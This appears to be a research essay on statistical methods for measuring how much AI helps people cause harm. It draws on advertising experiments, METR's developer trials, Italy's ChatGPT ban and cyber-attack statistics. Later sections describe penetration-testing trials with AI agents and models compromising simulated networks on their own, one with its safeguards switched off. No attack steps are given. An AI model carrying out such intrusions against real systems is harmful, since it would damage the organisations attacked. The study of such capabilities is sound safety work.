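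Pooling across tasks improved precision the most at Active Site. For the core sequence, the interval for the risk ratio narrowed from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. The new interval is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios. Narrowing it that much without pooling would take nearly four times as many participants. The gain depends on AI affecting easy and hard tasks in related ways.

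### Learning the base rate and combining trials

Planning a trial requires an estimate of how many people succeed without AI, and Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies to improve it. A pilot has to be quite large to help. If the true rate is 6.6%, a pilot of 20 people has a one in four chance of containing no successes. Even with 76 people in Active Site's control group, the five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.8% to 14.5%. Detecting a doubling would take about 800 people per arm at the lower rate and 120 at the higher. Researchers can avoid guessing this rate by recruiting until a fixed number of people have succeeded, as some medical trials do.

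In the METR article, Righetti counts the new estimate of novices' ability among the trial's main benefits. In principle, a known base rate could let later trials use far fewer participants. If researchers knew that exactly 6.6% of people succeed without AI, they could detect a doubling with 137 people who all had AI, instead of 636 people in two arms. But the comparison would be observational, so a higher success rate might reflect more able participants or a better-equipped laboratory rather than the AI.

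Righetti also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. If the trial recruited a control arm throughout, successes would accumulate without this problem.

Researchers can also combine separate trials. Four trials the size of Active Site's would together have about 300 people per arm, nearly enough to detect a doubling from 6.6%. Running them at Righetti's proposed rate of two a year would take two years, and the result would be an average over several generations of models. Lewis and Rao describe the same compromise in advertising. A firm that kept running $500,000 experiments might learn its average return, but each experiment would be too noisy to show how a particular campaign differed from that average.

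Combining results also requires researchers to publish enough detail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the number of people in each arm, averages and standard deviations, and, where possible, data on individual participants. Current practice falls far short. Of the nine entries in the table by Vaccaro and colleagues, four have no sample size and only one has public data.

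### When a small descriptive study is enough

The Los Alamos argument for "description over power" is convincing when the aim is to learn how AI helps or misleads people. If 30% of novices run into a problem, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five participants will do so, and an observer can then see what caused it.

In the pilot, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Romero-Severson and colleagues correctly call these results consistent with uplift, but they are also consistent with no uplift. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time. The experts who watched also helped participants who were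 stuck, which let the researchers observe more of the task but makes the success rates harder to interpret.

A small study is least useful for showing that uplift is below some limit. This requires an upper bound on the effect, and failing to detect an effect is not enough. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits that researchers set beforehand. Suppose AI has no effect and 6.6% of people succeed in each arm. A trial needs about 175 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that AI adds less than 6.6 percentage points. To show that it adds less than one point, the trial needs about 7,600 per arm.

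The Los Alamos group answers that regulators and developers do not currently face a go/no-go decision, but Amazon's study suggests that some developers already do. Gupta and colleagues report that when the radiological results crossed the threshold, the company changed the model's training and content filters before releasing it widely, then retested it to check that it had fallen below the threshold.

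## Keeping some people without AI: holdouts, regional experiments and staged releases

Sample-size calculations usually assume that everyone in one arm gets the treatment and nobody in the other arm does. But many people assigned to see an advertisement never see it, and people assigned to work without AI can often open a chatbot on their phones. Advertising researchers have found good ways to deal with the first problem. Keeping people away from AI is harder, and it gets harder as more people rely on it.

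### How a simple holdout dilutes the effect

A simple holdout measures the intention-to-treat effect, the difference in average sales between the treatment and holdout arms. If the advertisement reaches only a share $s$ of the treatment arm and adds $\Delta$ to the average sales of the people it reaches, the difference is $s\Delta$, because the people it doesn't reach add noise but no effect.

If a share $s$ of people see the advertisement, the average effect is $s$ times as large as it would be if everyone saw it. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the smaller effect takes $1/s^2$ times as many people. If one person in ten sees the advertisement, the experiment needs 100 times as many people as it would if everyone saw it. Dividing the average effect by $s$ gives the effect on those who saw the advertisement, but it doesn't make the effect easier to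 detect because it also divides the standard error by $s$.

Leaving the unexposed people out of both arms would be better, but the company can identify them only in the treatment arm. Nobody in the control arm saw the advertisement, so the company cannot tell who would have seen it. Comparing the exposed people with the whole control arm would bring back selection bias.

### Placebo advertisements and ghost ads

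One solution is to show the control arm a placebo, usually a charity's public service announcement. People who see the placebo are treated as the people who would have seen the campaign's advertisement. Mobile Dev Memo's *Measuring advertising incrementality using ghost ads* describes this and the intention-to-treat comparison as the two most common designs.

Placebos cost money because someone has to pay for the charity's advertisements. They also work badly with modern delivery systems, which try to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. If the system shows the charity's advertisement to people who give to charity and the campaign's to people who buy shoes, the two exposed groups will differ even before they see the advertisements.

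Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, proposed recording when users in the control arm would have seen the advertisement. When a user in either arm opens a page, the platform runs its usual auction with the campaign included. If the campaign wins and the user is in the treatment arm, the platform shows the advertisement and records it. If the user is in the control arm, the platform records a "ghost ad" and shows the runner-up's advertisement. Researchers then compare only the users with a record in each arm. The same delivery system selects both groups, and nobody has to pay for placebo advertisements.

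The comparison now includes only a share $s$ of each arm, and the effect on those people is the full $\Delta$. The experiment therefore needs $1/s$ times as many people instead of $1/s^2$. The table shows how many times larger each experiment must be than one in which everyone sees the advertisement, assuming that spending varies about as much among exposed people as among unexposed people.

| Share who see the advertisement | Simple holdout | Ghost ads |
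|---|---|---|
| 77% (the median in Facebook's experiments) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |

Some platforms cannot tell exactly which users would have seen an advertisement, so they predict this for users in both arms. One such system recorded more than 100 million predicted ghost ads a day. Johnson and colleagues used the method to test an online retailer's retargeting campaign, which advertises to people who have already visited the retailer's site. The campaign raised visits by 17.2% and purchases by 10.5%. The researchers estimate that the method gives advertisers the same precision as the older designs for a tenth of the spending or less.

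Only a company that controls the auction can record ghost ads. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues, 2017) explains the difficulty for MediaMath, which buys advertising slots for advertisers. If MediaMath assigned users to the control arm after winning an auction, it would pay for slots and then waste them. It therefore assigns users before bidding, and some people in the treatment arm never see the advertisement because a rival outbids MediaMath. The rival probably bid more because it expected those users to buy, so the people who do see the advertisement may be poorer prospects than those who don't.

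Like the advertising platform, AI companies see every request sent to their own servers. In principle (this is an inference from the advertising design), a company could withhold a new capability from randomly chosen accounts and record each account's first request that would have used it. Comparing only the accounts that made such a request would avoid the dilution. Later requests would not be comparable, since a refusal can change what someone asks next.

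For misuse, however, the company's records would not show whether anyone went on to do harm. And no company could justify answering a random half of the requests it believed to be dangerous.

### When one person is in both arms

Chalasani and colleagues also describe how interference can hide an effect. Advertising systems often assign devices or browser cookies, rather than people, to treatment or control, and the average American owned nearly four connected devices. If a system assigns each of a person's four devices by a coin toss, the owner of a control device has a seven in eight chance of seeing the advertisement on another device. If seeing it on any device has its full effect on everything the person buys, a comparison of devices would find only an eighth of the true effect.

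MediaMath's clients and their measurement partners usually found no lift, or even negative lift. Chalasani and colleagues blame errors like these, partly because the results seem inconsistent with companies' willingness to spend billions of dollars on advertising. Contamination could shrink a real effect almost to zero. But eBay also spent heavily on advertising that barely raised its sales, so spending is weak evidence that advertising works. Most of these researchers worked for MediaMath, which earns money when companies advertise.

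### Regional experiments

A regional experiment assigns whole regions to an arm of the study. It can still measure an advertisement's effect when someone sees it on a phone and buys on a laptop, or tells a neighbour about it, as long as this all happens within one region. eBay tested its search advertising this way.

Jon Vaver and Jim Koehler set out the method at Google in *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments* (2011). They record each region's sales for a few weeks, randomly choose some regions in which to change the advertising budget, and then estimate

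$$y_{i1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_{i0} + \beta_2 \delta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_{i0}$ and $y_{i1}$ are sales in region $i$ before and during the test, $\delta_i$ is the change in advertising spending that the experiment caused, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the extra revenue from an extra dollar of advertising.

The drawback is that people in the same region have the same weather, employers and local news, so their spending tends to rise and fall together. A second person from a region therefore adds less information than a person from somewhere new. If each region has $m$ people and the correlation between two people in the same region is $\rho$, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

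$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If an experiment assigns 200 regions of 10,000 people each, and the correlation between outcomes within a region is only 0.001, the design effect is $1 + 9{,}999 \times 0.001$, or about 11. The 2 million people then give only as much information as about 182,000 people assigned individually. An experiment that assigned all 2 million individually would almost always detect the effect of Lewis and Rao's typical retail campaign, but the regional experiment would miss it almost three quarters of the time.

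| People | Regions | Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent number of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 200 | 0.001 | 11 | 182,000 |
| 20 million | 200 | 0.001 | 101 | 198,000 |
| 2 million | 400 | 0.001 | 6 | 333,000 |
| 2 million | 200 | 0.0001 | 2 | 1 million |

Splitting the same people into twice as many regions nearly doubles the information an experiment provides, while having ten times as many people in the same regions barely increases it. Reducing the correlation between people in the same region helps most. Later methods do this by pairing regions with similar sales histories and randomly assigning one region in each pair to the treatment, so that changes common to both regions cancel out.

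An AI company could likewise release a model in some regions before others. Countries would be the easiest regions to use, but there are only about 200 of them, and they differ from one another far more than American media markets do. Misuse is also so rare that most regions would record no cases. In cyber attacks, the attacker and the victim may be in different countries, so the number of victims in each region would be a poor measure of how much the model helped attackers there.

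### Keeping AI out of a control arm

Researchers may be able to stop a control group from using AI inside a single room, though they cannot keep AI out of a whole country. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and having the control group and the AI group work at different times. They also suggest an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit they used AI without losing their pay.

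If a share $s$ of the AI arm and a share $c$ of the control arm use AI, and it helps both groups equally, the measured effect is $(s-c)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the average effect of using AI. The trial then needs $1/(s-c)^2$ times as many people as one in which everyone in the AI arm and no one in the control arm uses AI. At Active Site, almost everyone in the AI arm opened the models and four control participants admitted to using AI, so the trial needed about 18% more people. If the seven who gave no answer had also used it, the figure would be about 45%. If 40% of the control arm had used AI, the trial would have needed three times as many people.

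Some interviewees would exclude participants who broke the rules, but this carries the same risk as excluding those with poor attendance. If the people who turned to AI were struggling, excluding them would make the control arm look more capable than it was. It is safer to keep them in the analysis and use their admissions to estimate $c$.

Laptops that block AI work best in short studies. Over several weeks, participants can run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at home or talk to friends who use AI. Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off, since longer and more realistic studies give the control group more chances to get help from AI.

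The treatment can also change. One interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity study found that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at once, the trial still measures an effect, but of a changing product. If they get it at different times, people in the same arm receive different treatments.

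*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. If the model runs on a company's servers, this requires the company's cooperation. Researchers can fix the version of a downloaded model themselves by keeping the file, although downloadable models are the hardest to withhold from a control arm.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

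Sometimes an outside event takes AI away from people who did nothing to cause it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Economists compared the change in Italian programmers' output with the change in other European countries over the same days. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that without the block, output in Italy would have changed as it did in the other countries.

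In the first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found that output in Italy fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered.

A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a very different conclusion. They recorded whether each of more than 36,000 users was active on a given day and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their work. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users code with faults they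 could not easily recognise.

A third analysis, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found an 8.7% fall in productivity just after the ban. The same event therefore appeared to halve output, leave it unchanged or reduce it slightly, depending on whom the researchers studied and how they measured output. A natural experiment has no protocol written in advance, so researchers make many of these choices after the event.

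The ban also did not cut off all access to AI. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked. *Beyond Code* points out that workarounds dilute the estimated effect, just as unexposed users do in an advertising experiment. But finding workarounds and reorganising work that depended on ChatGPT both take time, and some of the lost output may have come from this disruption, which would not affect someone who had never used AI.

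Uncertainty is another problem, because only one country had a ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky account for repeated observations of the same user, but not for anything that affected all Italian programmers that week. Their sample has about 18,700 less experienced users in four countries. A correlation of just 0.001 between users in the same country would give a design effect of nearly six, making the standard errors more than twice as large. None of the gains for less experienced users would then be significant. They also repeated the analysis for two periods without a ban and found mostly small, insignificant differences. This is somewhat reassuring, but two periods are too few to show how often a country has an unusual week.

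### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A more recent interruption affected one model rather than a whole service. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used the older Opus 4.8 throughout.

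The suspension was almost complete. Fable 5's share of the treated developers' labelled work fell from 82.3% to 0.9%. After access returned, it recovered to only 26.9%. Hua measured how often projects accepted the developers' proposed changes within seven days. This rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

This 1.4-point figure is diluted because developers used Fable 5 for only some of their work. Its share averaged about 54 percentage points higher in the two periods with access than during the suspension. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives 2.6 points, close to Hua's estimate of 2.7 for each change made with Fable 5.

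Hua concludes that Fable 5's higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work, but the acceptance rate for code changes is a weak test of this. Before the release, projects already accepted 92.7% of these developers' changes, so the rate could rise by at most 7.3 points. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of accepted changes had been approved by the person who wrote them. A better model might also save hours of work without changing the acceptance rate.

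The treatment also changed. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with new guardrails and limited access. Hua's estimate averages the periods before and after the suspension, so it combines two versions of the product.

### Staged releases

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thinks researchers neglect staged releases. Companies often cannot give a new product to everyone at once, so an experiment would add little burden. If server capacity determines who gets access first, the early and late groups may be similar. A lottery for places on the waiting list would be better because it would make the assignment random.

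Staged releases suit research on ordinary work, where companies can often see the results, much better than research on misuse. When a company is worried about a model, it may give early access only to customers it trusts, who are the least likely to misuse it. People waiting for access would still have every rival model. And as with the Fable 5 suspension, a staged release compares people who have the new model with people who have the previous one, not with people who have no AI.

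### METR's disappearing control arm

METR's research on software developers shows how quickly a control arm can become impractical. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them faster (*METR's developer productivity research*, 2026), so METR would have got the direction of the effect wrong if it had relied on their judgment instead of a control arm.

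In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

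Some people refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the time overall. If developers withhold from the trial half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving is only 12.5%. Random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate for the tasks in the trial, but those tasks no longer represent developers' normal work.

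An outside reanalysis supports METR's suspicion about the tasks that developers held back. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the pattern extends to the held-back tasks, the trial underestimated the effect.

Other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

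Advertisers rarely face this kind of selection, because Facebook's control users do not know that an ad is being withheld and cannot refuse to go without it. Misuse trials face some of it. Researchers usually choose the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones they would prefer to do with AI. But people who rely heavily on AI may decline to join, or may drop out if assigned to the control arm, and they may be the people AI helps most.

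### Replacing the control arm

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which might persuade more people to work without AI. It is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. This would stop developers from choosing tasks strategically, but it might deter even more of them from joining, and it would reduce statistical power.

Surveys cost less than experiments. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR is sceptical of the size of that estimate, with good reason given the 2025 trial. METR also warns that AI changes which tasks people choose, so its effects on old tasks, new tasks and the value of the work can differ greatly. The same may be true of misuse. A trial with a fixed task would miss any harm from people attempting things they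 would not have tried without AI.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating how long tasks would take without AI and measuring only how long they take with it. Testing a new model on 50 tasks would cost about $10,000. But any error in the estimated times becomes an error in the uplift, and estimates of performance without AI can be far off. Forecasters predicted nearly twice the success rate that Active Site's control arm achieved.

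Records from inside an AI company offer more detail but are hard for outsiders to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR privileged access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even with access, METR's researchers thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

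### Comparing one model with another

Developers who refuse to work without AI may still accept an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published in November, that randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

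This design solves several problems at once. Nobody has to work without AI, participants cannot choose their tasks, and both arms have a capable assistant, which should reduce the temptation to cheat. But 1.8 is the added effect of the newer model, not the total uplift from AI. If the two speed-ups multiply,

$$\text{Fable 5 over no AI} = 1.8 \times (\text{Opus 4.6 over no AI})$$

If Opus 4.6 tripled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 5.4 times as fast as people without AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 80% of their normal speed, Fable 5 would make them 1.4 times as fast. The pilot cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The ratio between the models could also change with a different task, or if they were compared at a different level of performance.

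For some decisions, the added effect is the right quantity to measure. If Opus 4.6 is already available to everyone, a company deciding whether to release Fable 5 needs to know what Fable 5 would add. But repeating this comparison with each new model can hide a large total increase. If four successive models each made people 1.8 times as fast as the last, together they would make people more than ten times as fast, yet each would pass a rule that allowed anything short of a doubling. An interviewee in the research by Paskov and colleagues calls this the "boiling frog" problem.

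Researchers could multiply the results of successive comparisons to estimate the total change, but the errors accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of about 20%, the standard error for a chain of five is about 45%. Comparing every new model directly with the same old one would avoid this. An old open-weight model would be a good choice, since no company can withdraw or update it. Researchers would need to measure that model's uplift against a control arm without AI only once, ideally while they can still recruit one. They might have to adjust for changes in the participants, though, because people with years of practice using AI may get more out of the old model too.

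## Cyber: what attack counts and human trials can show

Biological attacks are too rare to count, but governments and companies record hundreds of cyber attacks every month. If the number jumps soon after new AI tools appear, some of the increase may have other causes. eBay's simple before-and-after comparison was misleading for this reason, because most of the apparent loss in clicks was seasonal. With cyber attacks, we also need to know who decided that AI was involved, and whether victims or investigators changed what they look for and report.

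### More reports in Britain and Japan

In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned British organisations about AI agents that search for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gives no count. The current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so investigators may recognise AI-assisted attacks more often than other attacks. They will also recognise more AI-assisted attacks as the tools become better known, even if attackers use the tools no more than before.

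The total number of attacks may have risen less. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both reports are compatible with a "marked rise" if it became visible only later in November, or if existing attackers switched to AI without attacking much more often.

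The table uses figures from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, whose *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts companies' reports of personal data leaked through unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
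| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

These preliminary figures count reports, not attacks. Companies must report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, and a contractor and its client may both report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a surge in breaches at shared suppliers that began in October. It reports that a single attack on a Japanese information service in November caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. That attack came too late to affect the table, but a few like it could account for hundreds of reports.

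Public alarm may also have increased reporting. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 12 October, Japan's ruling party was warning of "a state of emergency in cyber space". But alarm should mainly add reports of small or doubtful cases, and reports of leaks affecting more than a million people also jumped. So part of the rise is probably real, unless many of those 22 reports describe the same few attacks.

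The Commission's figures don't cover the use of AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the news site Nippon.com, makes that connection, saying that many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered" with AI's help. It doesn't explain who thinks so or how they can tell.

### Twice as many flaws

Security researchers list publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck reports that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

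Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, the number they exploit roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,370, when the total rises from 48,150 to 97,664.

Other lists show smaller increases. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by a third. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a 67% rise in the monthly rate. VulnCheck's share implies a total many times larger than Google's, so the count depends heavily on what each organisation includes. But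 all three sources point to more exploitation.

It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. A VulnCheck researcher quoted by Cornelißen thinks, plausibly, that AI accounts for most of the new flaws, but this is a judgement. VulnCheck attributes only 442 of the flaws to Anthropic, whose search programme is among the best known. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing both discovery and exploitation. Attackers now exploit published flaws faster, but Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" this is because they find the work easier with AI.

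Most of the discoveries are not misuse. Microsoft issued 1,415 security advisories in October, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws. When a researcher finds a flaw with AI and the manufacturer fixes it, the discovery may prevent an attack. But it may also cause one, because publishing the flaw alerts attackers to a weakness in every computer that hasn't been updated. We can't tell from the number of flaws which effect is larger, just as eBay couldn't tell from clicks whether its advertising increased sales.

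Counts of published attack code can also overstate the number of real attacks, because some entries contain no working code. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that this is the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject an entry. AI-written descriptions and placeholders are more common than real AI-written attacks.

### Credit for being present

Calling an attack AI-caused because investigators found an AI tool is like crediting a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked. This comparison is an inference that none of these sources makes. Suppose a country records 1,000 attacks in a month, none of them using AI. A new AI tool appears, and the next month there are 1,300 attacks, 600 of them using AI. Under the last-click rule, AI is credited with all 600. But attacks without AI fell from 1,000 to 700, so if nothing else changed, 300 of the 600 replaced attacks that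 would have happened anyway, and the incremental effect of AI is the other 300.

Published warnings usually give only the equivalent of the 600, and often they omit even that. To estimate the incremental effect, an agency would also need to count attacks with no sign of AI, using the same methods before and after.

The last-click rule can also give AI too little credit. Someone who plans an attack with a chatbot and then carries it out by hand may leave no trace of the chatbot. An AI-assisted attack may also do more damage than the conventional attack it replaces. The National Cyber Security Centre found that the new tools exploit no new kinds of weakness but make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers could perhaps have done all of this before, but many targets were not worth the labour. Some of these attackers would therefore not have acted without the tools, unlike the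 boot buyer, who would have bought the boots without the advertisement.

AI companies' own records cover only the misuse they detect. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and investigations. The records show what these people asked Claude to do, but not what they would have achieved with other tools.

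### When a sudden rise is good evidence

A before-and-after comparison can still be convincing if the change is too large for the rival explanations. Japan's daily reports rose by a factor of 5.1 between September and early October, which we can split into two parts:

$$5.1 = \text{change in attacks} \times \text{change in reports per attack}$$

If the number of attacks did not increase, each attack must have produced five times as many reports on average. More diligent reporting could explain this alone only if companies had previously reported fewer than one breach in five. Ordinary seasonal variation is also unlikely to explain a fivefold jump in a few weeks. Shared suppliers are a more plausible explanation, because one attack on a supplier can produce reports from many clients. If attacks on suppliers raised the average number of reports per attack by a factor of 2.5, the number of attacks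 only doubled.

The Japanese regulator could test this by grouping reports that describe the same attack. It could also look at leaks with causes other than hacking, such as lost laptops and misaddressed emails. If reports of those leaks stayed flat while reports of hacking rose fivefold, a general increase in reporting would be unlikely to explain the rise. eBay similarly used its Google traffic to correct for seasonal changes.

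Even a real rise in attacks might come from one new criminal group or one flaw in widely used software. The British warning makes causes specific to Japan less likely, since both countries saw changes from about September. Evidence that the extra attacks show signs of AI tools, while other attacks continue at their old rate, would make a good case that AI caused the rise, even without randomisation. The published figures do not yet include this evidence.

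### Trials with people

Few trials of AI assistance in cyber attacks are public. Paskov and colleagues' interviews covered 16 uplift studies in cybersecurity and other fields. Three of those studies were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early study by Meta. Sixty-two employees, half of them security experts, all spent an hour on a hacking exercise with only a search engine, then an hour with Meta's Llama 3 as well. Any improvement in the second hour therefore includes the benefit of an hour's practice. Amazon's comparison of first and revised plans has the same flaw.

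Other studies compare AI with people but leave out one of the groups needed to measure uplift. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) entered AI agents in open hacking competitions against human teams. The best AI team finished in the top 5% in one competition, but the best agent ranked 859th in a larger and harder one. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed people who worked with AI, and separately ran agents on the same 17 challenges. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) studied a single student with no hacking experience. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a pilot study of defensive work, has a better design. Each participant repairs some flawed programs with AI and others without it, and hidden tests catch repairs that only appear to work.

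*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative public trial. The researchers recruited 40 people for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. They matched participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network. The researchers also had the agent attack the network once on its own.

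| Outcome | People alone | People with AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

AI alone ranked first on number of findings but last on access to the internal network. A benchmark for this task could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the human mattered, depending on which measure it used. For misuse, access to the internal network is probably closer to the harm, and the risk ratio on that measure for people with AI is 4.3, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 13 if we ignore the pairing. With twenty people per arm, the trial could detect an effect this large but could not estimate it precisely. The best individual score, 158, still came from someone working without AI.

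Those 13 successes are less independent than they look. Twelve of the 13 people first got inside through the same entry point, so much of the AI arm's advantage may come from one weakness that this model was good at finding. People who use the same model have correlated results, like people in the same region in an advertising experiment. Researchers would have to test more networks, rather than more participants, to learn how the model performs elsewhere.

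The single run of AI alone is also weak evidence that the agent needed a person. If the agent's chance of getting inside were 65%, the same as for people with AI, one run would fail about a third of the time.

### When the AI can work alone

Newer models have already succeeded on a different network without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the British institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. In April, the institute reported that the first model to complete an easier network had succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

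Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on that network. The model ran with its safeguards switched off, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. Current attack tools are easy to detect, so the rate against a defended company could be much lower.

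Uplift studies were designed for an AI that advises a person. Once the AI can do the whole task, a study needs people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. Write their success rates as $P_H$, $P_{HA}$ and $P_A$. Then

$$\text{uplift} = P_{HA} - P_H \qquad\qquad \text{what the person adds} = P_{HA} - P_A$$

A trial with only the first two groups can measure uplift but cannot show whether the person still matters. Suppose 5% of novices succeed alone and 60% succeed with AI, an uplift of 55 points. If AI alone succeeds 10% of the time, the novices are contributing a great deal, and a shortage of capable people still limits attacks. If AI alone also succeeds 60% of the time, anyone with access and money can do as well. The third group, AI alone, can also reveal that AI does worse with a person than without one, as it did with novices on some of the biology tests.

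The AI-alone figure cannot replace the other two. The Zero Energy result gives $P_A$, but calculating uplift also requires the rate at which people break into the same network without AI. For a novice, that rate may well be near zero, in which case the uplift would be close to $P_A$ if the novice let the model run on its own. For a skilled team, the rate could be much higher, which would make the uplift smaller.

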